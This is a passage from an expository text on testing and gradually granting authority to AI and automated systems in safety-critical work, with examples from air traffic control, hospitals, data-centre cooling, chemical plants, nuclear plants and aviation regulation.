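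Testers then have to judge the disagreements. Suppose a system matches the controller's decision in 850 of 1,000 cases. Testers learn very little from that 85% agreement rate, because in many of the other 150 cases the controller may have turned an aircraft left where the system would have turned it right, and both were fine. A fair method is to replay each case to experienced operators up to the moment of the decision, then show them the two actions in random order without revealing which is the system's. The operators should first decide whether each action is acceptable, and then which is better. They should also review a sample of the 850 matches, since the controller and the system can make the same mistake, especially if the system learned from controllers.

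When the system and the operator disagree, testers can't assume that either was right. Operators get tired and overlook things, so the system may have found a real error. But the operator may have heard something on the radio that isn't in the data. In air traffic control, the outcome seldom shows which was right, because most poor decisions end well.

Disagreements are easier to judge if the system shows what it was reacting to. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched the agents Hawk and Falcon in a simulator and commented aloud. The display marked the aircraft that an agent treated as relevant. In one case Hawk was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, and a controller objected that the speed difference was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that difference, the gap shrinks by five nautical miles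 in 25 minutes.

The controllers concluded that Hawk was overly cautious. Without the markings, they would have seen only an instruction that nobody needed. The same agent failed its examination for not being careful enough, so calling it too cautious or too bold in general would be misleading. Reviewers need to sort disagreements by type of situation before drawing conclusions from the totals.

### A silent trial in a hospital

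Doctors call shadow running a silent trial. In medicine the correct answer often becomes known later, which makes a model's predictions easier to judge. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a model that predicts which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a build-up of urine, have an obstruction. The model ran on new patients as they arrived, and the clinicians who treated them didn't see its predictions.

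The team measured performance by the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with an obstruction than to one without. On this measure, a perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The model's result was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial.

The team traced the collapse to differences between the new patients and the old data. The infants' ages were distributed differently, the proportions of left and right kidneys with obstructions had shifted, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. The first result shows that a model that scores well on old data can fail on new patients a short time later. It came from one model at one stage of development, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. The team found the failure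 without affecting any patient's treatment.

Even in medicine, the correct answer may be known only for some patients. If a doctor sends an infant home without further tests that the model would have recommended, nobody may ever learn whether the infant needed them. Testers who leave out such cases will mostly check the model on patients whom doctors already suspected of having a problem.

### Project Bluebird's trials with real traffic

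Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025, describe Bluebird's plan for a shadow trial in 2026. A link would carry live flight data out of the operations room at Swanwick, which houses the London Area Control Centre. An agent would then give instructions to digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. Because the link is one-way, neither the agent nor an intruder could use it to reach the operational system.

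By then the researchers had done preparatory runs with recorded traffic. The most advanced agent at the time controlled flights over London between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the layer above and commented on its work. The Alan Turing Institute, one of the partners, called the results promising, but Karp and Iannotta give no figures. Some of the controllers' comments were about the simulator rather than the agent, for instance that an aircraft wouldn't have entered a sector at that place. Such comments are useful because an agent's score means little if the simulator is unrealistic.

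It isn't clear how far the live trial has got. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* described the trial as an aim and the ability to take in live data as still under development. In the same month, Pepper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, wrote that a live feed already let the simulator copy current traffic. As of October 2026, NATS and its partners don't appear to have published any results from a live trial. NATS (2026) did announce that a platform based on the simulator technology had helped to assess candidates for controller training in autumn 2025.

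### What shadow running can't show

In ordinary shadow running, the operator's actions determine what happens next. If the system would have turned an aircraft too late, the log records a poor proposal, but the controller has already turned the aircraft in time. A minute later, the system is working from traffic that the controller has kept well spaced, so it is never tested on the consequences of its own decisions.

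Shadow running therefore hides the compounding errors of plain copying. The copied policy that never recovered from its first error averaged 4.9 mistakes per run when it acted by itself. In shadow running, the operator in effect corrects it after every step, so it would average only 0.1, the same as a policy that recovers at once. The two policies would look the same in the log, although the first makes about 50 times as many mistakes when acting by itself.

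Bluebird's simulator partly solves this problem. Researchers can choose one or more sectors in which the aircraft obey the agent, while the simulator replays all other traffic from recorded or live data. The agent then has to deal with the consequences of its decisions for as long as an aircraft stays in its sector. However, the real controllers in adjacent sectors can't react to what the agent does. If it sends an aircraft out at an awkward level, no controller objects, and the aircraft that arrive over the next half-hour are the same ones that arrived in reality.

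After a few minutes, the agent's aircraft are in different places from the real ones, so testers can no longer compare its decisions with the human controllers' one by one. They have to compare overall results, such as the fuel used, the number of instructions and the share of aircraft that met their exit conditions. The agent's aircraft also fly as a model predicts, so errors in the model affect the agent's score but not the controllers'.

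In a hospital, treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. For example, software might predict at noon that a patient will develop a dangerous infection by evening. A nurse unaware of the prediction notices that the patient looks unwell, and a doctor starts antibiotics at one o'clock. The patient stays stable, so the prediction counts as a false alarm. Reading scans is less prone to this problem, because one patient's result doesn't change the next patient's image. But a silent trial hides the software's results from radiologists, so it can't show how they would behave if they saw them.

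### How many clean trials are enough

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails in one trial. If trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A system with a high failure rate is unlikely to produce a long clean record, so a clean record counts against high values of *p*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

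(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The bound is therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim of under 1 failure in 10,000, 3/*n* has to be at most 1/10,000, so *n* must be about 30,000. The exact formula gives 29,956. The approximation is poor for very small *n*, so the first two rows of the table use the exact formula.

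| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that could still be true (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 3, as in the controllers' examination | 63% |
| 8, as in the gallbladder experiment | 31% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent that completed all three examination exercises without an error could still fail most exercises of that kind. Examiners accept three exercises as enough for students because they know a great deal about people in general, and because students get years of further training and supervision.

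A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim needs some 47,000 trials. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 cases, ten times better than the claim, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. Organisations should therefore decide in advance what they will do after one failure. If they fix the fault and keep adding to the old total, the calculation is no longer valid, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

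A simulator can run large numbers of trials. If each trial is a half-hour exercise, 30,000 of them take 15,000 hours in real time. Bluebird's simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, according to Pepper and colleagues, so one copy could finish in 12 and a half days. The simulator could count losses of separation at that speed, but instructors judge whether an agent ensured separation by watching it. Watching 15,000 hours of exercises would take one person nearly nine years of full-time work. The attempts to calculate ensured separation are therefore important, because without a reliable calculation nobody can test the college's safety standard on a large scale.

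### Why 30,000 trials may be worth much less

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials are flights from 300 busy mornings, with 100 on each. Flights on the same morning share the same wind, runway directions and traffic streams. In the extreme case where each morning's flights all succeed or all fail together, there are effectively only 300 trials, and the bound is 1%, a hundred times weaker. The correct bound will usually lie between these two values. Testers can reduce the problem by spreading the trials over many days and sectors instead of taking every flight from a few.

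Testing also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Flights from October to March include few summer thunderstorms, and a record from before an airline changes its descent procedure is little guide to later flights. The infants in the silent trial differed enough from earlier patients to make a good model useless, and testing it on more old images with the same differences would have been just as falsely reassuring.

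Rare hazards are a separate problem because they can be missing from test flights as well as training recordings. Suppose a hazard affects 1 flight in 100,000 and never comes up in the 30,000 trials. The system might fail every time the hazard occurs, and the claim of under 1 failure in 10,000 flights could still be true.

Testing the hazard separately is far more efficient. If the system handles 300 simulated examples without failing, its failure rate for that hazard is below 1% at 95% confidence. Since the hazard affects 1 flight in 100,000, it would then cause less than 1 failure per 10 million flights. This method depends on realistic examples and a good estimate of how often the hazard occurs, and it works only for hazards somebody has thought of. In Bluebird's simulator, people still have to set up emergencies such as radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand, but Pepper and colleagues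 plan to automate this.

Finally, the number depends on what counts as a failure. In its examination, Hawk had no losses of separation but failed to ensure separation six times. Failures to ensure separation happen more often than losses, so testers can measure their rate with far fewer trials. Testers then need evidence of how often these failures lead to losses of separation, which may be different for a machine than for a person.

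### Building confidence from past safe operation

The rule of three uses only the test record as evidence. An organisation also knows how the system was designed and how it performed in examinations and shadow running. Bayesian methods can combine this knowledge with the test record. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed an argument of this kind for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety* (2021). They wanted a sound way to make decisions about the early stages of use, when nobody can yet have enough experience to prove a very low accident rate.

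The idea formalises what cautious organisations already do, which is to start on a small scale and do more if nothing goes wrong. A simple version of the argument shows how much confidence this justifies.

Let *c* be the initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault and will never fail within its scope. With probability 1 − *c* it does have a fault, and then it fails in each case with some unknown probability *q*. The system has handled *n* cases without a failure. The chance of at least one failure in the next *m* cases is

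(1 − *c*) × [(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*+*m*</sup>] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The numerator is the probability that the system is faulty, gets through the first *n* cases and then fails in the next *m*. The denominator is the probability that the system gets through the first *n* cases, whether or not it is faulty.

Nobody knows *q*, so a cautious assessor uses the value that gives the worst result. That value is large enough to make a failure in the next phase plausible, but small enough that the system could have got through the earlier cases without one. With *c* = 90%, 1,000 clean cases and 1,000 more to come, it is about 1 in 1,400, which gives a 2.6% chance of a failure in the next phase. Before the first 1,000 cases, the assessor could only say that this chance was at most 10%.

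The worst case depends only on the initial confidence and on how long the next phase is compared with the clean record so far:

| Length of the next phase | Initial confidence 50% | Initial confidence 90% | Initial confidence 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean record | 2.6% | 0.37% | 0.035% |
| The same as the clean record | 17% | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| Ten times the clean record | 40% | 7.3% | 0.72% |

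This supports expanding in small steps. A short trial achieves little if a full launch follows immediately. With 90% initial confidence, a next phase ten times as long as the trial carries a risk of up to 7.3%, not much lower than the initial 10%.

Under the rule of three, 1,000 cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the next 1,000 cases would have a 95% chance of at least one failure. The Bayesian calculation puts that chance at no more than 2.6% from the same record. The difference comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence that the system had no fault, so the 2.6% is unreliable if that confidence was a guess.

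Confidence that a system will never fail is harder to justify when the system is learned. An engineer can read Hawk's rules and argue that they cover every crossing conflict, but can't do the same with a network's fitted values. An assessor can instead assume that the learned system fails at most once in a million cases, which adds roughly *m* divided by a million to the risk of a failure in the next *m* cases. That addition is negligible for the next 1,000 cases but not for the next 500,000.

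The argument also requires that the evidence behind the initial confidence exclude the clean record, or the assessor will count the same cases twice. The system and its operating conditions must stay the same, which rules out online learning and means that updates need separate assessment. Somebody must also notice every failure, which may not happen. If a controller corrects the system's late turns without reporting them, the record stays clean, but it reflects the combined performance of the system and an attentive controller, so it supports only continued operation with such a controller.

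A year of clean shadow running doesn't count as a year of safe operation, because the system never had to handle the effects of its own decisions. It can raise the initial confidence, but the clean record in the formula starts at zero on the day the system first affects the process. The first phase of real use should therefore be short, and the system should have little authority while an operator can still undo its mistakes.

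## Raising the system's authority in steps

Once a system has passed its tests, it usually starts by advising operators. The organisation can then let it act when an operator approves, later let it act unless an operator vetoes, and finally let it act with review only afterwards. These four steps are roughly levels 4, 5, 6 and 7 on the ten-level scale. Each step reduces the operator's chance to stop a mistake, so each needs its own evidence.

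### What changes from step to step

Suppose a control centre has a system that slows jets on their way to an airport. The table gives reasonable conditions for moving this task from one step to the next. A real centre would add its own numbers.

| Step | What the operator sees | Time to respond | What opens the next step | What sends the task back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A proposal to carry out by hand | Until the last time to decide | Experienced operators find the proposals acceptable and early enough to use | Operators often rework the proposals, or get them too late |
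| Consent | The exact action, ready to send | Until the proposal expires | The system's error rate before any correction is low enough | An operator approved an action that reviewers consider unsafe |
| Veto | The action and a countdown | The length of the countdown | Few actions needed a veto, and operators stopped those that did | An unsafe action went out, or a veto came too late |
| Later review | Alarms, and a record of past actions | None before the action | Only a wider scope is left to add | The system broke a limit, or a review found an unsafe action |

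Before moving the system beyond consent, a centre has to count all the mistakes in its proposals, including those that controllers corrected and those they approved without noticing. Suppose the system proposes 400 speed changes a week and two of them are unsafe. If controllers catch 80% of the unsafe ones under consent, an average of 0.4 a week reach an aircraft. If they catch only half under veto, where people tend to check less carefully, one a week does. Under later review, both unsafe changes do. A centre that counted only the mistakes that reached aircraft during the consent phase would therefore underestimate the risk of later review by a factor of five.

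Veto also needs enough time for the operator to do something else instead. If *L* is the time left until the last time to decide, *V* the countdown and *R* the time the operator needs to work out an alternative, the system has to show its plan within

*L* − *V* − *R*

In the head-on conflict from the first section, the controller has 90 seconds to decide. The countdown takes 20 seconds and finding another solution takes 30 more, so the system must show its plan within the first 40 seconds. If it shows the plan after 80 seconds, the countdown ends ten seconds after the deadline, too late for even the system's own solution to work.

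Requiring consent also has a weakness, because the system does nothing if the operator is too busy to respond. A missed speed change may only waste some fuel, but a missed climb could lead to a collision. Consent is therefore the safer step only when the action can wait. For urgent actions, a centre has to weigh the risk of a wrong action against the risk of an unanswered request, or keep such actions out of the system's scope.

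Lowering the system's authority should be much easier than raising it. An increase can wait for a meeting and several signatures, but any operator on shift should be able to lower the system's authority at once. The organisation should write down the conditions for lowering authority before it starts raising it, because after a year of good results people tend to explain away the first bad one.

A task doesn't have to reach the last step. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners about how organisations use AI in software engineering. It proposes that a system's authority should match the organisation's ability to test, contain and oversee it, because too much authority creates dangerous risks and too little creates pointless work. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, and writing software differs from running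 a plant. Still, it fits the cases below, in which organisations stopped at very different steps.

### Who accepts a task

Accepting the system requires several judgements, and no single group can make all of them. Operators can judge whether it acts as a competent colleague would, early enough, and in a way that would let them take over, but they can't tell from watching it whether it fails once in 10,000 cases or once in a million.

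Engineers have to argue that the task is safe by listing what could go wrong, including the learned part producing nonsense, and showing what would stop each failure from causing harm. Managers decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. They also control the budget for fallback staff and answer for the decision if it goes wrong. The regulator checks the argument from outside and can refuse permission.

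These groups can reach different conclusions about the same system. The controllers might be satisfied with the speed-control system's instructions, while the engineers might point out that if its data link fails, eight aircraft will be flying at speeds no controller chose. The managers would then have to decide whether to pay for a second controller who could step in. If only the controllers had signed, nobody would have dealt with the data link. The written record should therefore show who accepted what, for which software version, scope and authority, and under which conditions the task goes back a step.

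Regulators are still learning how to judge such arguments. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs a project in which experts from across the nuclear field examine a new technology together before anyone applies to use it. Its first cycle dealt with AI for real-time monitoring of nuclear plants and included a mock safety case, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). An exercise like this can expose disagreements about what counts as sufficient evidence while no application is pending.

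### Cooling Google's data centres

A well-known move from advice to direct control took place in Google's data centres, where fans, pumps and other equipment keep thousands of servers cool. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, introduced a system that recommended cooling settings. Staff checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves.

According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the staff asked for the next step because following the system's recommendations took too much effort. They had still learned from it, for instance that spreading the cooling over more machines helped. The later version works in five-minute cycles, so an operator who spent one minute approving each of the day's 288 sets of actions would need almost five hours a day.

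In 2018 Google announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly. Each cycle works like this:

1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards actions it has low confidence in, and chooses the combination that uses the least energy within a list of safety limits.
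4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against a second set of limits and carries them out.

The operators wrote the list of limits in step 3, so they still determine in advance which actions are possible, although they no longer approve each one. The second check takes place inside the building, so a faulty instruction from the cloud still has to pass it.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Besides the confidence estimates and the double check, the system monitors itself continuously for broken limits and stays in constant contact with the building. If it breaks a limit, control moves automatically and gradually to a neutral state, so that the equipment doesn't change settings suddenly. Conventional rules are available as a backup. Operators can override the AI or leave AI control whenever they like.

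The savings reported for the advice stage and for direct control aren't directly comparable, because the first is an "up to" figure and the second is an average. At the advice stage, DeepMind claimed a cut of "up to 40 percent" in energy for cooling. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives this as around 40%. Direct control started with a 12% improvement over the historical baseline and reached about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao explain that they kept the system within a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. They planned to widen the range later.

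They attribute the rise from 12% to 30% to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples. That may be right, but their graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure and the system had been in control for about nine months, so some of the rise could come from earlier months dropping out of the average. All the figures are Google's own, and the post doesn't report how often operators took over or how often the system fell back to the conventional rules.

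Google and DeepMind later tried the approach in buildings they didn't run. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls, and reports savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at another. These savings are much smaller than the data-centre figures, though the buildings and baselines differed.

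### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, took a similar approach with the chemical company JSR to control a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. The two substances in this column have similar boiling points, and rain or snow could upset the process by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automation couldn't control the column under these conditions, so experienced operators set the valves by hand.

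Yokogawa (2022) describes how the two companies prepared the system:

1. They built a simulator from the plant's design information, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm practised in it.
2. They checked the resulting model against past operating data, looking at whether it was stable and what it did when problems occurred.
3. They checked it with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
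4. They connected it to the plant's existing control system, with a plan for malfunctions and with the interlocks still working. An interlock blocks an operation unless certain conditions are met.

Yokogawa doesn't specify whether operators carried out the model's instructions in the third stage, so it could have been shadow running, advice or something in between. Yokogawa built and maintained the AI system, while JSR set the problem, supplied the plant data and evaluated the system's safety. JSR would have suffered the consequences of an accident, so the safety evaluation was not left to the seller alone.

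The system then controlled the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. Operators monitored it, and "basically, no human intervention was required". The products met the specification and JSR shipped them. Even if each day counts as an independent trial, 35 days without a problem are consistent with a problem rate of up to 8% of days, and the test covered only winter. A longer test, begun after a maintenance shutdown, is more informative because by March 2023 the system had been running for almost a year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C.

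ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, then agreed to adopt the system formally (Yokogawa, 2023). For one column, it took more than two and a half years to get from the start of the project to adoption. The same model stayed in use even though the plant had been modified during the shutdown. Yokogawa presents this as evidence of robustness, but it is hard to judge how demanding the changes were without details of them.

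Yokogawa also claims that the system cut steam use and CO₂ emissions by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote limits the comparison to steam used for keeping the liquid at the right level, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole plant. The claims of stable quality, no problems and less stress for operators also come only from the companies. Neither announcement includes the number of alarms or takeovers. The strongest evidence is that ENEOS Materials, the plant's owner, chose to keep the system after a year's experience, although the company also shared in the publicity.

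Neither Google's account nor Yokogawa's describes a phase in which operators approved or vetoed individual actions. Both systems relied on limits and a safe fallback instead. That works well for frequent, small adjustments to a process that can return to a neutral state. It wouldn't transfer easily to an air traffic controller's clearances, because an aircraft that has just turned towards another has no neutral state to return to.

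Other plant suppliers now describe the same progression. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, written for the automation company Honeywell, Ford (2026) describes a system at a Texas refinery that predicts possible alarms up to ten minutes ahead. He also describes a pilot at Borouge's Ruwais plant in which an AI agent corrected abnormal situations itself "with minimal operator oversight". He argues that organisations need explicit rules for what AI may recommend, what it may carry out, and when people or existing controls take precedence. The article gives no other results for the Ruwais pilot, and dealing with abnormal situations is much harder than saving steam in normal ones.

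### Advice on traffic around Washington

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has limited its newest air traffic tool to giving advice, but has still met strong opposition. It began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. The company Air Space Intelligence built the tool under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

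SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours, days or weeks ahead. Specialists use its forecasts to recommend schedule changes. The recommendations go to the FAA's national Command Center and then to local facilities, whose leaders can accept or decline them. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a planning layer and states that controllers remain responsible for separation. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, goes further, saying in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision."

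WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so couldn't speak to its effect on controllers. Don Beyer, the congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport, said he had learned that controllers received no training before the launch. In Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he calls for an immediate suspension. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy dismissed his criticism as "complete stupidity" and said the software only helps people make better decisions about weather and schedules.

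On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. According to Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*, their letter asked whether the agency had formally decided to put the tool into service, whether anyone had signed a safety risk assessment, and whether the agency had shortened any reviews to meet the launch date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather or with poor data. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, adds that they asked about the first 90-day evaluation, the standards for expanding the tool, and who is responsible if a recommendation contributes to an incident. The FAA has said it is still testing the tool and training staff.

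Beyer's phrase "AI air traffic control system" overstates what SMART does. A bad schedule doesn't by itself put two aircraft on a collision course, and controllers still separate the traffic. But the FAA's answer was that a human always decides, and it didn't specify which human. Suppose SMART suggests delaying ten departures by 15 minutes to avoid a storm, and a facility leader accepts. The ten flights may then reach a controller's sector at the same time as a stream of arrivals, and she has to handle the extra traffic though she had no say in the decision. One question in the letter is whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a suggestion once their leaders have accepted it.

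The FAA both runs American air traffic control and regulates aviation, so any safety review comes from another part of the agency that bought the tool. This makes a published safety assessment more valuable than it would be with an outside regulator.

An organisation that consults operators late loses information it can't easily recover. Before the launch, controllers could have named the situations in which a sensible schedule causes trouble two sectors away, and the testers could have tried them. The controllers could also have helped define success before anyone had results to defend. After the launch, it is hard to reconstruct how busy they would have been without the tool. Google's staff, by contrast, shaped the next version of their system, and the veteran operators in Japan judged the model's instructions before it controlled any valves.

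Late consultation can also make a sound tool harder to introduce. Alaska Airlines already uses related software from the same company. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of the airline says its dispatchers were sceptical too, and that it took a while to persuade them the software was a decision aid. This is a manager's account, but it suggests the FAA would have faced doubts even with better preparation, and could have started answering them earlier.

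### Nuclear plants

American nuclear plants also use AI to inform people. IEEE Spectrum reported in early October 2026 that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been given the chance to adopt AI that year, and that most had taken it. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the article, says the products mainly help staff search records, prepare documents for the government and find out how someone solved an earlier problem.

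The developer's announcement supports this reading. Atomic Canyon (2026) made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant available to North American plants in August after a six-month pilot. Staff can ask questions in plain language and get answers with links to the source records, or search reports of past events at other plants. A troubleshooting function is still in development. One user is Constellation Energy, which has 26 reactors. Its senior vice president, Frank Sturniolo, says the company is exploring how AI can help employees find and apply existing expertise, and he mentions no role in controlling a reactor.

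Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told IEEE Spectrum that because of regulation and risk, he doesn't expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term. An AI's wrong answer about a maintenance record can still mislead an engineer, but the engineer can check the record before anyone touches the equipment.

Some advice is moving closer to operations. Nuclearn (2026), another supplier, says several nuclear plants use its Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with maintenance records to help staff diagnose alarms in real time. The staff still decide what to do, but a system kept at the advice step can still influence their decisions. If it wrongly suggests that an alarm is a nuisance, they may leave a real fault alone, and they have less time to check than someone preparing a report.

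What keeps AI away from the controls is less certain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no rules specific to AI and considers its existing rules sufficient, according to Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*. The piece also claims that four reactors have AI in "live operational environments", which could mean anything from document search at a working plant to something much closer to the reactor. The boundary seems to depend on general safety rules and the companies' caution.

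Some people want AI to have a larger role in safety-critical work. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that a US Department of Energy scientist described a future in which AI and nuclear power are closely linked, at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that AI laboratories are investing in the nuclear companies they expect to buy power from, and that this conflict of interest could weaken safety culture. If it did, the managers who accept the risk of a new system would be under pressure from the people selling it. This is a good reason for the regulator's judgement to be independent of both the managers and the sellers.

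### The European aviation levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to specify in advance how much evidence each kind of AI needs. Its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* sorts systems by how they share work and authority with a person. Level 1 is assistance, level 2 is teaming, and level 3 is advanced automation, which includes what people usually call autonomy.

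| EASA level | What the system does | Closest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the person gather or understand information | None, as it proposes no action |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Advice |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the person's direction | Consent |
| 2B | Shares decisions with the person, who supervises and can step in | Veto |
| 3A | Decides and acts itself, and the person can override it when alerted | Later review |
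| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None, as no operator is involved |

The right-hand column is only an approximation, because EASA's levels don't depend on countdowns. Levels 2A and 2B differ mainly in how the person and the system work together. At 2A, the system helps with the person's goal according to a fixed division of tasks. At 2B, they work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation develops, so they need to communicate well. A system could move from 2A to 2B with no change in its software's accuracy if the centre allowed tasks to change hands during a shift.

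The concept paper is non-binding guidance. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of data, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal is a non-binding draft that sets out general requirements for levels 1 and 2. A second proposal is supposed to adapt these requirements to individual fields such as air traffic management.

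A European version of SMART would probably count as level 1B, so its developers could already follow fairly detailed guidance. Maastricht's plan to let ARGOS control basic flights by itself is harder to classify. It may fit level 2B if controllers supervise those flights, but it belongs at level 3A if they look only when an alert sounds. EASA has defined level 3A but does not yet have a comparable set of requirements for it.

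## Updating or withdrawing an accepted task

An organisation will eventually want to change an accepted system to correct mistakes, adapt it to new aircraft or scanners, or add another task. Any of these changes can break parts of the software that already work or make operators' knowledge of it out of date.

### How a new task damages an old one

When a model uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for several tasks, training it on a new task can make it lose its ability to do an earlier one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

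A model with a single parameter, *w*, can show how this happens. Suppose its error on a control centre's speed-control task is (*w* − 1)², which is lowest when *w* is 1, and its error on a new task, deciding when jets should descend, is (*w* − 3)². If developers train the model on speed control and later only on descents, *w* moves from 1 to 3, and the speed-control error rises from 0 to 4. The second round of training includes no speed-control cases, so it does nothing to prevent that rise. Real networks have so many parameters that one setting may suit both tasks, but training on only one task is unlikely to find it.

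Tasks can also interfere with each other even when they share no parameters. The centre may have accepted automated speed control while controllers chose the descents, and automated descents while controllers chose the speeds. With both systems running, the descent system clears a jet to the same level as another jet 8 miles ahead. The speed system then slows the leading jet by 30 knots. The gap shrinks by half a mile a minute and reaches the 5-mile minimum after six minutes, although each instruction was reasonable alone.

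Testing each task alone can't reveal how tasks affect each other. For example, if two 20-second veto countdowns start together, the controller has an average of 10 seconds for each. Five tasks form 10 pairs and ten form 45, so a centre can't test every pair in all conditions. It should start with pairs that act on the same aircraft or need the same operator's attention.

### Protecting the tasks that already work

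One defence is to freeze the old task's parameters and train only additional ones. In the example, developers would keep *w* at 1 and let the descent task use *w* + *b*. Setting *b* to 2 gives both tasks an error of zero. The old task can't improve from new data, but it still gives the same output for the same input. Developers also have to freeze everything the old task depends on. If they update a trajectory predictor that both tasks use, the frozen speed-control module will receive different inputs and may give different instructions.

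Another defence is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the training for the new task. With only one parameter, this leads to a compromise, where *w* is 2 and each task has an error of 1. A larger model may avoid this compromise. Developers have to include rare cases deliberately, because a random sample can miss them. If 50 of 100,000 old flights met thunderstorms, a random sample of 1,000 flights will include only 0.5 storm flights on average. Developers also need to have kept the old data, which privacy rules may prevent in a hospital.

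Regression tests show whether these defences worked. Testers keep a set of cases out of training, run each new version on it, and compare its results with the old version's, case by case. The set should cover every accepted task, and testers should add to it whenever operators find a mistake. They should also count deferrals, because a new version can avoid errors by passing more cases to operators. Testers should hide some cases from developers, as in the controllers' examination.

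Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, built some of these checks into a prototype for the US Navy, which hopes to track activity on aircraft carrier decks automatically. The prototype has two sets of parameters, one that stays fixed and one that learns from incoming data. The learned set replaces the fixed one only if the learned set meets the safety and performance standards and the fixed set either fails them or performs worse. A human supervisor must also approve the change, unless this requirement is switched off in the settings. A monitor repeats a stored test to detect forgetting, and can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down.

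The last defence is staged release, in which a new version runs in shadow, then in one sector, and only later everywhere. Suppose a version fails once in 2,000 flights, and a centre has 20 sectors that each handle 100 flights a day. The version would fail about once a day if released everywhere and about once in 20 days in one sector, so the trial limits the harm. But a week's trial covers only 700 flights and has just a 30% chance of revealing the fault. A first week without failures is therefore weak evidence that the version is safe, and the centre should keep the old version ready to restore. Controllers who move between sectors also need to see which version is running.

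### Why a more accurate update can make the team worse

Operators who have worked with a system for a year know roughly where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will need to return to hospital. She has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

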